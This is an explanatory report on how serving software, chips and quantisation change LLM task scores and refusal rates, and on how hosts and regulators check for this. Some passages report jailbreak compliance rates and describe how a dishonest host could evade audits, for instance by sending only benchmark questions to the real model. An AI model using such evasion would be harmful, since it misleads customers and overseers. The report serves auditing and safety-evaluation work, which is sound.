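Pape and colleagues compared five serving programs, with the widely used transformers library as the reference. They ran five models of 4 to 30 billion parameters on an H100 chip, at 16-bit precision, with greedy decoding and one request at a time. They applied each model's chat format themselves so that prompt formatting would not differ between programs.

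The table shows the gap in percentage points between the highest and lowest scores across the six programs. SimpleQA contains short factual questions, and LiveCodeBench contains programming problems.

| Model | GSM8K | GPQA | SimpleQA | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.38 | 4.08 | 0.40 | 3.19 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.24 | 3.54 | 0.83 | 5.14 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.09 | 5.30 | 0.38 | 2.57 |
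| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 16.60 | 8.59 | 1.00 | 5.71 |
| Qwen3-Thinking-30B | 0.38 | 3.45 | 1.37 | 5.71 |

The two large gaps on GSM8K are clearly real. With Ollama, the DeepSeek model gave a different final answer from the reference on 27 per cent of the problems, and its score fell from 78.47 to 61.87 per cent.

Many of the gaps on GPQA could be due to chance. It has only 198 questions, and comparing the best and worst of six programs exaggerates the differences between them. If 10 per cent of answers flipped between any two programs, with gains and losses equally likely, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores would be about 4 points. Pape and colleagues ran every combination with 12 random seeds, but most combinations gave the same score each time, so the repeats add little evidence about which program is better.

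### Default settings behind the large gaps

Two default settings explain most of the loss on GSM8K. Ollama adds a marker for the beginning of the text, even when the user has already formatted the prompt, and LMDeploy did the same for the DeepSeek model. The other setting is Ollama's penalty on repeated words, which does harm in mathematics because a solution has to repeat numbers and terms. Pape and colleagues corrected one setting at a time:

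| Model and program | Default settings | Extra marker removed | Repetition penalty off | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Ollama | 74.30% | 82.64% | 75.97% | 84.23% |
| DeepSeek 7B, Ollama | 61.87% | 69.22% | 73.54% | 78.47% |
| DeepSeek 7B, LMDeploy | 73.54% | 78.24% | – | 78.47% |

For Llama, the gains from the two corrections add up to 10.0 points, almost exactly the gap to the reference. For the DeepSeek model in Ollama, they add up to 19.0 points, more than the gap of 16.6, so the gains must overlap if making both corrections does no more than close that gap. Pape and colleagues don't report a run with both corrections, but together they would probably restore most of the lost performance. Once LMDeploy's extra marker is removed, the remaining programs' GSM8K scores differ by less than a point for either model.

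Qwen3-4B was almost unaffected. Its chat format doesn't use a beginning-of-text marker, so Ollama didn't add one, and turning off the repetition penalty didn't change its score. A company that tested a new serving program on only this model could wrongly conclude that the program was safe for its other models.

Other differences between programs have smaller and less predictable effects. When two tokens have exactly the same score, transformers picks the one with the lower vocabulary number, while LMDeploy picks whichever its parallel code reaches first. Making LMDeploy follow the same rule as transformers lowered the DeepSeek model's GPQA score by 3.5 points (seven questions) and left Llama's unchanged. Turning off prefix caching raised some scores and lowered others. No optimisation of this kind consistently helped or harmed the models, which suggests that the score changes are mostly noise.

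### Refusals in different serving software

Pape and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B and the DeepSeek model on JailbreakBench, a set of harmful requests for testing jailbreaks. The DeepSeek model's rate of harmful compliance was 51.8 per cent in vLLM and varied by 8.9 percentage points between programs. Llama resisted the attacks well in every program, and its rate in vLLM was 2.0 per cent.

It is unclear how much of the 8.9 points comes from the default settings, because Pape and colleagues corrected those settings only on GSM8K and GPQA. The extra marker and the repetition penalty could plausibly affect refusals, since they strongly affected the same model's mathematics. Banterhearts' *Conclusive Report 134-137* (2026), which combines tests of small models on consumer chips, similarly lists among its safety findings "backend-driven template divergence", meaning that serving programs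 format the prompt differently.

Chance is another possible explanation. JailbreakBench's standard set has 100 harmful requests. If 20 per cent of the labels flipped at random between any two programs, the expected gap between the highest and lowest compliance rates among six programs would be about 8 points. That flip rate would be high for most models, but the DeepSeek model complied with about half of the requests, so many of them were probably borderline.

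Llama remained hard to jailbreak in Ollama but did worse at math and programming than in the reference program. It solved about 131 fewer of GSM8K's 1,319 math problems. An operator who moved the model to Ollama and reran only the jailbreak test would have had no reason to suspect a problem.

This is a good but limited counterexample to the idea that preserved refusals mean preserved task performance. Llama's refusals were so secure on this test that only a severe fault would have changed them, and nobody checked whether it refused harmless requests more often. The cause was also a configuration error that an operator can fix, not an unavoidable result of using different software. But a company would want its tests to catch this kind of error.

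### Moving to another chip

Changing the chip has a much smaller effect on task scores. Pape and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test on an L40, a different NVIDIA chip, for two models in all six programs. No score changed by more than 1 point, which agrees with Kübler and colleagues' result for A100 chips. Ollama's large losses appeared on both chips, as expected if they come from its settings.

*How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (Roig, 2026) tested much larger models and processed 172 billion tokens. Roig generated documents from a database of invented facts, so a program could mark the answers without a judging model. Some questions were about people or details that did not appear in the documents, so any specific answer to them was made up.

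Seven models ran on both NVIDIA's H200 and AMD's MI300X, with greedy decoding and about 32,000 tokens of documents. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Accuracy, H200 | Accuracy, MI300X | Invented answers, H200 | Invented answers, MI300X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 97.01 | 97.40 | 1.59 | 1.88 |
| GLM 4.6 | 92.81 | 93.26 | 8.68 | 7.04 |
| GLM 4.5 Air | 92.15 | 91.24 | 5.70 | 3.37 |
| Qwen3-Coder-480B | 89.80 | 90.54 | 14.93 | 13.00 |
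| Qwen3-235B | 89.26 | 90.20 | 22.82 | 20.24 |
| Qwen3-235B, FP8 | 87.97 | 88.21 | 25.25 | 24.31 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 79.98 | 79.64 | 28.87 | 28.57 |

Accuracy differed by 0.24 to 0.94 points. The rate of invented answers differed by up to 2.58 points, but two servers with the same H200 chips also differed by 2.38 points when running Qwen3-235B, which suggests that the chip itself had little effect. Invented answers were less common on the MI300X for six of the seven models. This could be a slight systematic difference, but a split at least this uneven would happen by chance about one time in eight.

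Roig also tested some models on Intel's Gaudi3, using random sampling. Across the seven models reported, each model's largest difference in accuracy between platforms ranged from 0.20 points to 1.45 points, the latter in a 3-billion-parameter model.

DeepSeek V3.1 was an exception. With 32,000 tokens, its accuracy was 2 to 3 points lower on the MI300X than on the H200, and with greedy decoding it invented answers 14.38 per cent of the time, compared with 6.35 per cent on the H200. The MI300X rate was exactly the same at two higher levels of random sampling, when some variation would be normal. Roig suspects the serving software, because the MI300X servers ran a version of vLLM about two months older, but the two scores alone are not enough to tell whether the software or the chip was responsible. The problem did not appear with 128,000 tokens.

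Because the software versions also differed, Roig's other results compare combinations of chip and software. The small differences show that changing both together had little effect on most models, which is what matters to an operator who has to change both. They don't rule out small chip and software effects that cancelled out.

### Different text, similar scores

A model can score about the same on two chips even when many of its replies differ. In *What Does a Harness Repair?*, Xu and Chen (2026) tested a 1.7-billion-parameter model tuned on the biology of ageing on an RTX 5090, then repeated the test in October 2026 on an RTX PRO 6000. Both runs used greedy decoding, identical requests and batch-invariant kernels. The tokens still differed in about 58 per cent of the replies, but accuracy changed by at most 1.0 percentage point for every combination of settings and question set. Of 54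 comparisons, 2 had a 95 per cent interval that excluded zero, about as many as expected by chance.

A model's score can stay nearly the same while many of its answers change. On 799 MMLU-Pro questions, the untuned version of the model scored 38.4 per cent on the RTX PRO 6000 and 39.2 per cent on the RTX 5090, but 7.8 per cent of its answers flipped between right and wrong. That works out to about 34 answers becoming right and 28 becoming wrong after moving to the RTX 5090. The 90 per cent interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 0.9 points to a gain of 2.4, so even this fairly large test does not quite show equivalence within 2 points.

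Xu and Chen ran SmolLM3-3B twice on the same type of chip, and none of its answers to 1,198 questions flipped between right and wrong. This makes it more likely that the chip caused the flips in the other model, although they did not test that explanation directly.

None of these chip comparisons measured refusals of harmful requests. The closest is Roig's test of invented answers, where the right response is to say that the documents don't contain the information. But a model declines those questions because it lacks information and refuses harmful requests because of its safety training, so one behavior doesn't reliably predict the other. The comparisons also cover only chips from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel, not Google's TPUs, Amazon's Trainium or Huawei's Ascend. An operator moving a model to any of those three should therefore run its own refusal tests.

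### How these effects compare with quantisation

*Technical Report 138 v2* puts the effect of quantisation on safety at 36.5 percentage points and the effect of batch size at 7.0. The first figure depends heavily on an extreme format. The researchers ran the three models in Ollama at 8, 4 and 2 bits and measured how many of 55 harmful prompts they refused:

| Model | 8 bits | 4 bits (Q4_K_M) | 2 bits |
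|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 98.2% | 96.4% | 60.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 96.4% | 100.0% | 81.8% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 80.0% | 76.4% | 20.0% |

Going from 8 to 4 bits changed the result by only one or two prompts per model, and one of the models refused more often afterwards. The large losses all came at 2 bits. Q4_K_M has also been among the 4-bit formats with smaller effects on refusals in other tests, so these results don't rule out larger losses with AWQ or GPTQ.

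Kübler and colleagues provide a fairer comparison of task performance because they tested every change on the same benchmarks. In Llama-3.1-8B, 4-bit weights flipped more than four times as many answers as a new chip or new software did, and only the 4-bit weights lowered the score, by 1.7 points.

Roig's figures allow a similar comparison for a much larger model, Qwen3-235B. Its FP8 copy was 1.3 points less accurate than the original on the H200 and 2.0 points less on the MI300X, while moving either version between the chips changed its accuracy by less than a point. The FP8 copy also invented answers more often on both chips. But with 128,000 tokens, the two versions' best scores were 79.9 and 79.8 per cent, so the loss may not be general.

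Kadadekar recommends testing quantisation first, then batching with the exact model and software that users will get, and finally the effect of other people's requests. This order makes sense if the serving software stays the same. If it changes, the operator should check the prompt format and default settings first, because Ollama's defaults are easy to correct and lowered the DeepSeek model's score by almost ten times as many points as 4-bit weights lowered Llama-3.1-8B's.

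## How is task performance checked on live services?

A model can do well in tests before release and still give worse answers once people use it, because a live service spreads requests over many machines and its operators keep changing the software. Companies and outsiders check for this in four main ways:

- A company tests its own service before and after a release, and its engineers judge from the results whether to continue or undo the change.
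- An industry benchmark accepts a speed result only if the system keeps a fixed share of the original model's score, such as 99 per cent.
- The maker of a downloadable model publishes tests for other companies that host it, with a minimum score or a target to match.
- Outsiders compare a service's replies with those of the original model, and flag the service if chance is unlikely to explain the difference.

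### Three faults at Anthropic

*A postmortem of three recent issues*, published by Anthropic in September 2025, describes in unusual detail how the company's own checks failed. Anthropic serves its Claude models on Amazon's Trainium chips, NVIDIA's GPUs and Google's TPUs. It applies "strict equivalence standards" so that users get replies of the same quality from each, but the postmortem doesn't state a margin or pass mark. Before a full release, engineers normally ran benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, then tried the change on a small group.

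Three faults got past these checks in August 2025. One began on 5 August, when about 0.8 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for a forthcoming version that could read 1 million tokens. On 29 August, a routine change to load balancing sent more short requests to those servers, and the misrouted share reached 16 per cent in the worst hour, on 31 August. On Amazon's cloud platform, the share peaked at 0.18 per cent. About 30 per cent of people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Some were affected much more than others, because the same server tended to handle a user's follow-up messages.

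On 25 August, a wrong setting on the TPU servers began giving high probabilities to tokens that made no sense in context. Some replies to English questions had Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. The problem affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for a few days and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

The remaining fault came to light when Anthropic fixed a rounding problem. Claude computes token probabilities in BF16, but the TPU compiler, which turns code into instructions for the chip, carried out some steps in FP32. Two steps could then give different results for which token was most probable, and that token sometimes dropped out altogether. Anthropic had added a workaround in December 2024. In late August 2025, its engineers rewrote the code to fix the cause and removed the workaround, which exposed the remaining fault. With some batch sizes and model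 setups, a fast approximate method for finding the most probable tokens could return badly wrong results, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. The bug affected Haiku 3.5 and possibly some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3.

Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The company also says it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms, and privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them with the load-balancing change.

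Such a fault can be hard to detect from a benchmark score, as a rough calculation shows. If a model normally gets 70 per cent of questions right, a fault that makes it fail 0.8 per cent of requests lowers its score by 0.56 points. If random sampling already flips 10 per cent of answers between runs, a one-sided McNemar test would need about 21,000 questions for an 80 per cent chance of detecting that loss. If the fault affected 16 per cent of requests, the score would fall by 11 points and about 100 questions would be enough, provided they were routed in the same way as users' requests. Real misrouted replies were probably not all wrong, so more questions would be needed in both cases.

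Anthropic has since developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run them continuously on the live systems. It added a test for unexpected characters to its release process and planned better tools for investigating user reports. It also switched to an exact method for finding the most probable tokens, which is slightly less efficient. These changes address the causes well, but Anthropic's account includes no benchmark scores from before, during or after the faults, so outsiders can't tell how much task performance fell.

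### Product changes in 2026

Users of Claude Code complained of worse results again in the spring of 2026. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes in the product:

- On 4 March, it lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium.
- On 26 March, it introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour.
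- On 16 April, it told the model to keep final replies to 100 words unless a task needed more.

Anthropic says the changes did not affect its API, through which developers send requests directly to the models, or the layer that runs the models. They were therefore product changes, which altered what the model received or how long it reasoned. The bug is a borderline case, because it came from an attempt to save computation when a user resumed an old session.

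Anthropic's tests again failed to catch the problem. Several weeks of internal testing showed no loss from the word limit, but one evaluation in a broader set run later showed a 3 per cent drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) reports that some users suspected the company of rationing computing power. Anthropic denies degrading its models on purpose. A fault, a product decision and deliberate rationing can all look the same to a user, which is one reason for checks that don't depend on the company's word.

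### Accuracy thresholds in MLPerf

MLPerf Inference is a benchmark, run by MLCommons, in which chip makers and other companies compete to run the same models quickly. Lower precision makes a model faster but can make it less accurate, so the rules also set a minimum accuracy. For Llama 3.1 405B, MLCommons set the minimum at 99 per cent of the 16-bit model's score.

Llama 2 70B has two targets, 99 and 99.9 per cent of the model's score at 32-bit precision. *Benchmark Suite Results*, which covers the rules as of version 5.1, lists 24,576 prompts scored with ROUGE, a measure of how many words and phrases a reply shares with a reference reply. On the version of ROUGE that counts single words, the 32-bit model scores 44.43, so a system needs 43.99 for the lower target and 44.39 for the higher one. The system's average reply must also be more than 90 per cent as long as the 32-bit model's, which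 stops it from passing with replies that end much too early.

The 99 per cent rule is fairly strict. If it applied to the benchmarks that Kübler and colleagues used, it would reject the 4-bit copies of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral, and the 8B model's FP8 attention cache, which lowered the score by 1.9 per cent from the baseline. The 99.9 per cent rule would be too strict for those benchmarks. It would allow the 8B model to lose only 0.04 points, and an unchanged model would fail more than a quarter of its reruns because of random flips. ROUGE gives partial credit and may vary less, but the rule still compares two averages without allowing for chance.

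Miro Hodak, a co-chair of the MLPerf Inference working group, told reporters that systems using 4-bit numbers still met these accuracy targets (AIwire, 2025). AMD used 4-bit weights for Llama 2 70B and gpt-oss-120b in version 6.0. *AMD Instinct GPU MLPerf Inference results* (Principled Technologies, 2026) reports that the chips it compared ran Llama 2 70B equally fast under both targets, which suggests that meeting the stricter one didn't require slowing a system down.

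This is decent evidence that 4-bit serving can preserve the wording of a model's replies. But ROUGE, like BERTScore, can give a wrong answer a high score, so it is a weak test of whether Llama 2 70B still does its tasks correctly. Also, MLPerf tests a system that a company has prepared for the competition, and customers may get different settings.

### Tests for companies that host a model

When a company publishes a model's weights, many other companies can sell access to it, and each chooses its own software and settings. Moonshot AI, which makes the Kimi models, found large differences between hosts in tool calls. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and compares the replies with those from Moonshot's own service. The main measure, F1, is:

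2 × requests where both call a tool / (requests where the host does + requests where Moonshot does)

Sampling makes results vary between runs even on Moonshot's own service. In repeated runs of Kimi K2 Thinking, the service's F1 score averaged 76 per cent and never fell below 75.81, so Moonshot accepts any host that scores above 73. For another version, K2 0905, the average was 84 and the cut-off is 80. Measuring this variation before judging other hosts is sensible, but Moonshot doesn't explain how it chose the margins.

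The table shows some results from November 2025.

| Model and host | F1 | Requests with a tool call | Calls in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| K2 Thinking, Moonshot | – | 1,958 | 100% |
| K2 Thinking, Fireworks | 73% or more | 1,703 | 100% |
| K2 Thinking, Chutes | 68.10% | 3,657 | 83.05% |
| K2 0905, Moonshot | – | 1,274 | 100% |
| K2 0905, Together | 80% or more | 1,266 | 71.96% |
| K2 0905, Groq | 69.52% | 1,042 | 100% |
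| K2 0905, Nebius | 50.60% | 644 | 84.47% |

The formula also implies that Chutes called a tool on about 1,910 of the 1,958 requests where Moonshot did, and on more than 1,700 others where Moonshot did not. Nebius called tools too rarely, missing almost 800 of Moonshot's 1,274 calls. The host Together called tools on mostly the same requests as Moonshot but often broke the required format. Moonshot advises hosts to add software that forces the model to follow the format, so this fault may have little to do with the model's ability.

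F1 measures how closely a host's model agrees with Moonshot's, not whether it succeeds at the task, so a host whose model made better decisions than Moonshot's would score lower. A tool call can also have the correct format but the wrong contents.

Moonshot later released a broader suite, described in *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*. It has six parts:

- a check of the host's settings
- OCRBench, a five-minute test of reading text in images
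- MMMU Pro, which tests whether the host prepares images correctly
- AIME 2025, competition mathematics with very long solutions
- the tool-call test
- SWE-Bench, a test of programming as an agent, which Moonshot has not released with the rest

Moonshot includes AIME because long replies can reveal attention cache bugs and quantisation damage that short benchmarks miss. This fits the experiments on 4-bit models, where mathematics scores often fell while multiple-choice scores held. The full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight chips each. Moonshot gives its own scores as a reference, including 98.4 per cent on AIME over 32 attempts per problem, but the announcement doesn't specify how far below them a host's scores may fall.

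The settings check comes first because Moonshot traced many of the bad benchmark results to wrong sampling settings. EvalScope's *Kimi-Vendor-Verifier (Param Compliance)* requires a host's API to accept the default temperature and repetition penalties and reject any other values. This check takes little effort, and default settings caused the largest losses when Pape and colleagues compared serving programs. MiniMax, another model maker, tests whether a hosted model replies in the requested language and keeps a tool's parameters in order, since some hosts rearrange them alphabetically.

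OpenAI published similar checks for its open gpt-oss models. *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* (Kundel, 2025) describes a quick test of tool calls. A host should pass with no invalid requests and score more than 90 per cent on two measures, pass@k and pass^k. Pass@k counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, and pass^k only if all of them do. A model that succeeds on half its attempts could score well on pass@k but badly on pass^k, so requiring both catches unreliable hosts.

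Kundel calls this only a smoke test and recommends also running three benchmarks: AIME with 16 attempts per problem, GPQA with 8, and HealthBench (a set of health questions) with one. If the results are "similar" to OpenAI's, the host has probably set up the model correctly. Kundel gives no margin for "similar", so two people could reach opposite conclusions from the same scores. Still, publishing comparisons seems to help. Willison (2025) notes that Artificial Analysis, which benchmarks AI services, updated its AIME results for gpt-oss-120b after several hosts fixed their faults.

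### Comparing samples of text

Outsiders can also test a host without its cooperation. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compared replies from commercial services with replies from the original weights. For each prompt, they collected several replies from both, sampled at the same temperature, and counted the positions at which two replies had the same token. They then computed a distance called the maximum mean discrepancy:

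average match within the original's replies + average match within the service's replies − 2 × average match between the two

Suppose two replies from the original match at 12 positions on average, two replies from the service also match at 12, and a reply from the original matches a reply from the service at only 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If the service ran the same model in the same way, all three averages would be about equal and the distance close to zero. A permutation test shuffles replies between the two groups to show how large a distance chance could produce.

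In simulations with about 10 replies per prompt, the test had a median power of 77.4 per cent to detect changes such as quantisation and watermarking. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 Llama services from nine companies in the summer of 2024. They compared characters because services often return only text. For each type of prompt, a service failed if its replies differed significantly from both the 32-bit and 16-bit versions of the original model in at least five of ten repeated tests.

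Eleven of the 31 services failed, including all four from Perplexity. Each audit cost less than a dollar. Perplexity's replies varied less than the original model's, and one of its models was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo, an entirely different model. All the services from Together passed, even though it was one of only two companies that disclosed changes of this kind, in its case quantisation. The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together, but its services could have passed without any bias, because the test could easily miss a small enough change.

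### How a dishonest host could pass

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested whether an audit could detect a host secretly using a cheaper model. Classifiers trained to distinguish the text of quantised copies from that of the originals were right 49 to 52 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model to identify itself didn't help either, because its answer gives the model family at best, and a hidden instruction can make that answer false.

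Gao and colleagues' test rarely detected quantised copies of three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Its power stayed below 20 per cent and was usually close to 5 per cent, the rate of false alarms. Gao and colleagues reported a much higher figure, and the reason for the gap is unclear. The test worked better on 70-billion-parameter models, but it again did no better than chance when only 20 per cent of replies came from an 8-bit copy and the rest from the original.

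A host could also recognise well-known benchmark questions and send only those to the real model. Even without such tricks, Cai and colleagues found that benchmarks rarely separated FP8 copies from originals. Qwen2-72B scored 86.83 per cent on GSM8K, and its FP8 copy scored 86.85 per cent. Llama-3-8B was an exception, scoring 20.43 per cent on MATH while its FP8 copy scored 15.24 per cent. But the copy's four runs had identical scores despite random sampling, so they may not have been independent.

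Comparing greedy replies is too strict a test, because across 100 prompts the services' replies never exactly matched those Cai and colleagues generated on their own machines. They recommend secure hardware that can prove which software and weights a service runs. This hardware reduced a busy server's total output by less than 3 per cent, but the host has to agree to use it. In *IMMACULATE*, Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026) propose cryptographic checks on a small fraction of requests, which reduce output by less than 1 per cent.

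### Tracking token probabilities

Some services return the log probabilities of the most likely tokens along with the text. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) use these to detect changes over time. They send the letter "x", ask for one token, and record the log probabilities of the top candidates. They repeat this several times, average each candidate's log probabilities, and compare the averages with those from an earlier date. A permutation test shows whether the difference exceeds the ordinary variation from batching and hardware.

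Three methods were tried on 290 slightly altered versions of five small models. The score below is the chance that a method gives an altered model a higher reading than an unaltered one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Score | Cost of hourly checks for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions from MMLU | 0.878 | $332 |
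| Gao and colleagues' text comparison | 0.670 | $146 |

The uncertainty ranges of the top two overlap, so the main advantage over the algebra questions is the price. Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 live services for more than four months and frequently detected likely changes, including nine across 14 services at Fireworks. They can't tell from this whether a company changed the weights, the software or the chips. Only 23 per cent of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, returned log probabilities.

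*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect model changes in services that return only text. It uses prompts for which the two most likely first tokens are almost tied. To find them, the researchers send short random prompts three times each at the lowest temperature and keep those that produce more than one first token. Even a tiny change in the model can break such a tie, so one of the tokens disappears from the replies. For most services, they found enough of these prompts with fewer than 1,500 requests. The method needs neither the weights nor the company's help, so outsiders could use it on closed models too.

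Honest hosts can also differ from the original in temperature, repetition penalties and hidden instructions. Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, allow for these differences when they test whether a host mixes in replies from a cheaper model. They run the claimed model themselves and measure how unlikely each of the host's replies is under that model. They then find the temperature at which the replies are, on average, as unlikely as expected, which accounts for most differences in settings, and count the replies that are still far too unlikely. A host fails if this count exceeds a limit of 5 to 8 out of 200 replies, depending on the model and type of request.

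Mei and colleagues tested 26 services that appeared honest, and none failed more than 7 per cent of simulated audits. Their method usually detected when 10 per cent of replies came from another model. It was much worse at detecting replies from an earlier release of the same model, and in one setting it never did. When Mei and colleagues allowed for differences in honest settings, neither Gao and colleagues' test nor the method from *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) had any power to detect 10 per cent substitution. Mei and colleagues adapted both of these methods themselves, so the comparison may favour their own.

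### The same text or the same performance?

A service that gave every possible reply with the same probability as the original model would do every task equally well. But an audit examines only a sample of replies to a few prompts, so a service can pass and still do some tasks worse. Fireworks' Llama-3.1-8B passed Gao and colleagues' test on continuations of Wikipedia articles but failed it on programming problems and instructions. An audit may also allow a change that lowers task performance. Mei and colleagues count 4-bit and 8-bit copies of the claimed model as legitimate, and the three hosts that served their Qwen model in 4-bit form passed almost every time. A quantised copy that had lost a third of its mathematics score could pass such an audit.

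A service can also fail an audit without doing its tasks any worse. Tracking log probabilities can detect a single step of further training, which is far too little to matter to most users. Gao and colleagues found that their distance measure was only moderately related to the difference in HumanEval scores, accounting for about 39 per cent of the variation (R² = 0.392). In one comparison, two versions of Llama-3.1-8B were far apart by this measure, but both failed nearly all the problems, one with incorrect code and the other with nonsense.

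Gao and colleagues note that a tester can compare whether replies are correct instead of comparing their tokens. This brings the test closer to task performance, but it does not measure net loss. The distance for each prompt becomes the squared difference between the service's success rate and the original model's. If the service always fails one problem that the original always solved, and always solves another that the original always failed, the distance is large even though the average score is the same. A customer who wants to know whether the service has become worse therefore still needs a paired test for a loss.

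Audits are most useful for deciding when to test further. An hourly probe costs almost nothing, and a customer could rerun a larger set of their own tasks whenever it detects a change. The probe would still miss a fault like Anthropic's misrouting if it reached only unaffected servers, so the customer should also repeat the task tests on a regular schedule.

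## Are refusals checked alongside task performance, and what would a joint check take?

Some companies test both refusals and task performance before they change how they serve a model. But the best-known public checks for companies that host someone else's model cover only task performance, and neither the European nor the Californian rules list lower precision or new hardware as a reason to retest. Showing that refusals and task performance both stayed within 2 percentage points would take about 2,100 harmful prompts and the same number of tasks. Most studies of refusals use a few hundred prompts.

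### What the published checks cover

Moonshot AI's test suite for companies that host its Kimi models does not check refusals, so a host could pass all six parts with a copy that had lost most of its refusals. The tool-call part might incidentally catch some over-refusal, because it compares how each reply ends and what any tool call contains. A host would score lower if its model declined a legitimate request that needed a tool. But if the host's model gave harmful advice where the original had declined, neither reply would call a tool, and the comparison would show no difference.

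Kundel's checks for hosts of OpenAI's gpt-oss models and MLPerf's accuracy target for Llama 2 70B have a similar gap because they measure only how well a model does legitimate work, not whether it refuses harmful requests.

Hosts may still test refusals privately. Anthropic normally ran safety evaluations as well as benchmarks before a full release, but its account of the 2025 faults gives no results from them, so outsiders don't know how large a drop in refusals Anthropic would have noticed or accepted.

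Developers usually publish their main safety results in a system card released with the model. To know whether those results apply to the version people use, a reader needs the precision, chips and serving software of the version tested, and whether the company repeats the tests when any of these change. The company may have tested the right version even if the card leaves this out. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares how eight developers report the set-up of their tests, using the EU's rules as the standard. The examples in those rules include computing time, tools and prompts, but not precision or chips.

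### When the EU's rules require a new assessment

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out how companies can meet these duties. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the duties are law. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 per cent of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

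The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a company's own quantised copy of its model as the same model. They name "distillation, quantisation, or merging of model weights" as techniques that make it hard to tell where one model ends and another begins, so they count everything a company does to its model after the main training run as part of one lifecycle. The company's duty to assess risks therefore continues after it quantises the model, but quantising alone doesn't trigger the process for a new model. Although the guidelines aren't binding, the Commission says it will base its enforcement on them.

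Under the Code, a company sends the EU's AI Office a Model Report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. The company must update the report if it has reason to think this explanation no longer holds, for example because the model's capabilities or tendencies have changed materially. The Code's examples of such changes are "further post-training, access to additional tools, or increase in inference compute". All three tend to make a model more capable. Lower precision and new chips are not on the list, but the list is not exhaustive, so whether they require an update depends on how much they change the model's behaviour.

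A 4-bit copy that gave more help with biological weapons would almost certainly count, because the Code lists training a model to refuse among its examples of safety measures. A copy that lost a third of its mathematics score probably would not count. The Code includes "lack of performance reliability" among the tendencies that can create systemic risk, but the loss would also have to undermine the company's case that the model is safe.

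If a deliberate change triggers an update, the company must complete a full risk assessment before releasing the changed model. For an accidental fault like Anthropic's, the company has a "reasonable amount of time" to complete the assessment after discovering the fault.

A company often can't tell whether a change is material without testing. The Code partly deals with this by requiring lighter tests at trigger points that the company chooses and justifies. Under the Code, risk assessments should also consider "the computing resources available at inference time", because these can affect how well safeguards work. A company could reasonably make every change of precision, chip or serving software a trigger point, but the Code doesn't require this.

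### A safety exemption that a worse model can pass

The Code relaxes some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one the company has already assessed. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the old one on relevant light benchmarks, "within a negligible margin of error". This makes sense for dangerous skills, since a model that is worse at chemistry is less useful to someone making a weapon. But a test for preserved task performance would have to check that scores had not fallen, and a copy that had lost half its ability would easily pass this one.

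Refusals come under another condition. The company must know of no difference in safeguards or other characteristics that could foreseeably raise the risk materially, and must have no other reason to think the risk has risen. A company might know of no difference because it never tested the copy's refusals. Relying on that would be hard to defend now that several studies have found large refusal losses in 4-bit copies, but the Code doesn't explicitly require a refusal test here. It also gives no number for "negligible", a word many developers used in the equivalence claims Singh audited.

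The Code is stricter about the quality of full evaluations. Samwald and colleagues' examples of good practice include using large enough samples, measuring statistical power and documenting how the test environment differs from real use. A company that tests a model at 16 bits and serves it at 8 should document that difference. The Model Report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. If 2 per cent of replies had become harmful, five samples would have a less than 10 per cent chance of including one, so the AI Office would need to use its right to ask for more.

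Outside testers may also miss the affected version, because under the Code they get access to the most capable version on the market, while far more people may use a cheaper quantised one. The public sees even less, because companies publish only a summary of the Model Report, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. So a company could have tested the exact version it serves and reported the results to the AI Office without any public document showing that it did.

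The Code's transparency chapter covers a wider range of models. It requires companies to update their technical documentation for relevant changes, "including in relation to updated versions of the same model" (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*, an unofficial copy of the text). A company might therefore have to record a new format, but it would not have to show that the model still works as well.

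### Copies made by other companies

The rules are weakest for copies made by someone other than the developer. According to the European Commission, a company that modifies someone else's model takes on the legal duties of a provider only if its changes significantly affect the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The suggested threshold is a modification that uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Quantisation needs only a tiny fraction of that, so a host that makes its own 4-bit copy will almost never reach the threshold.

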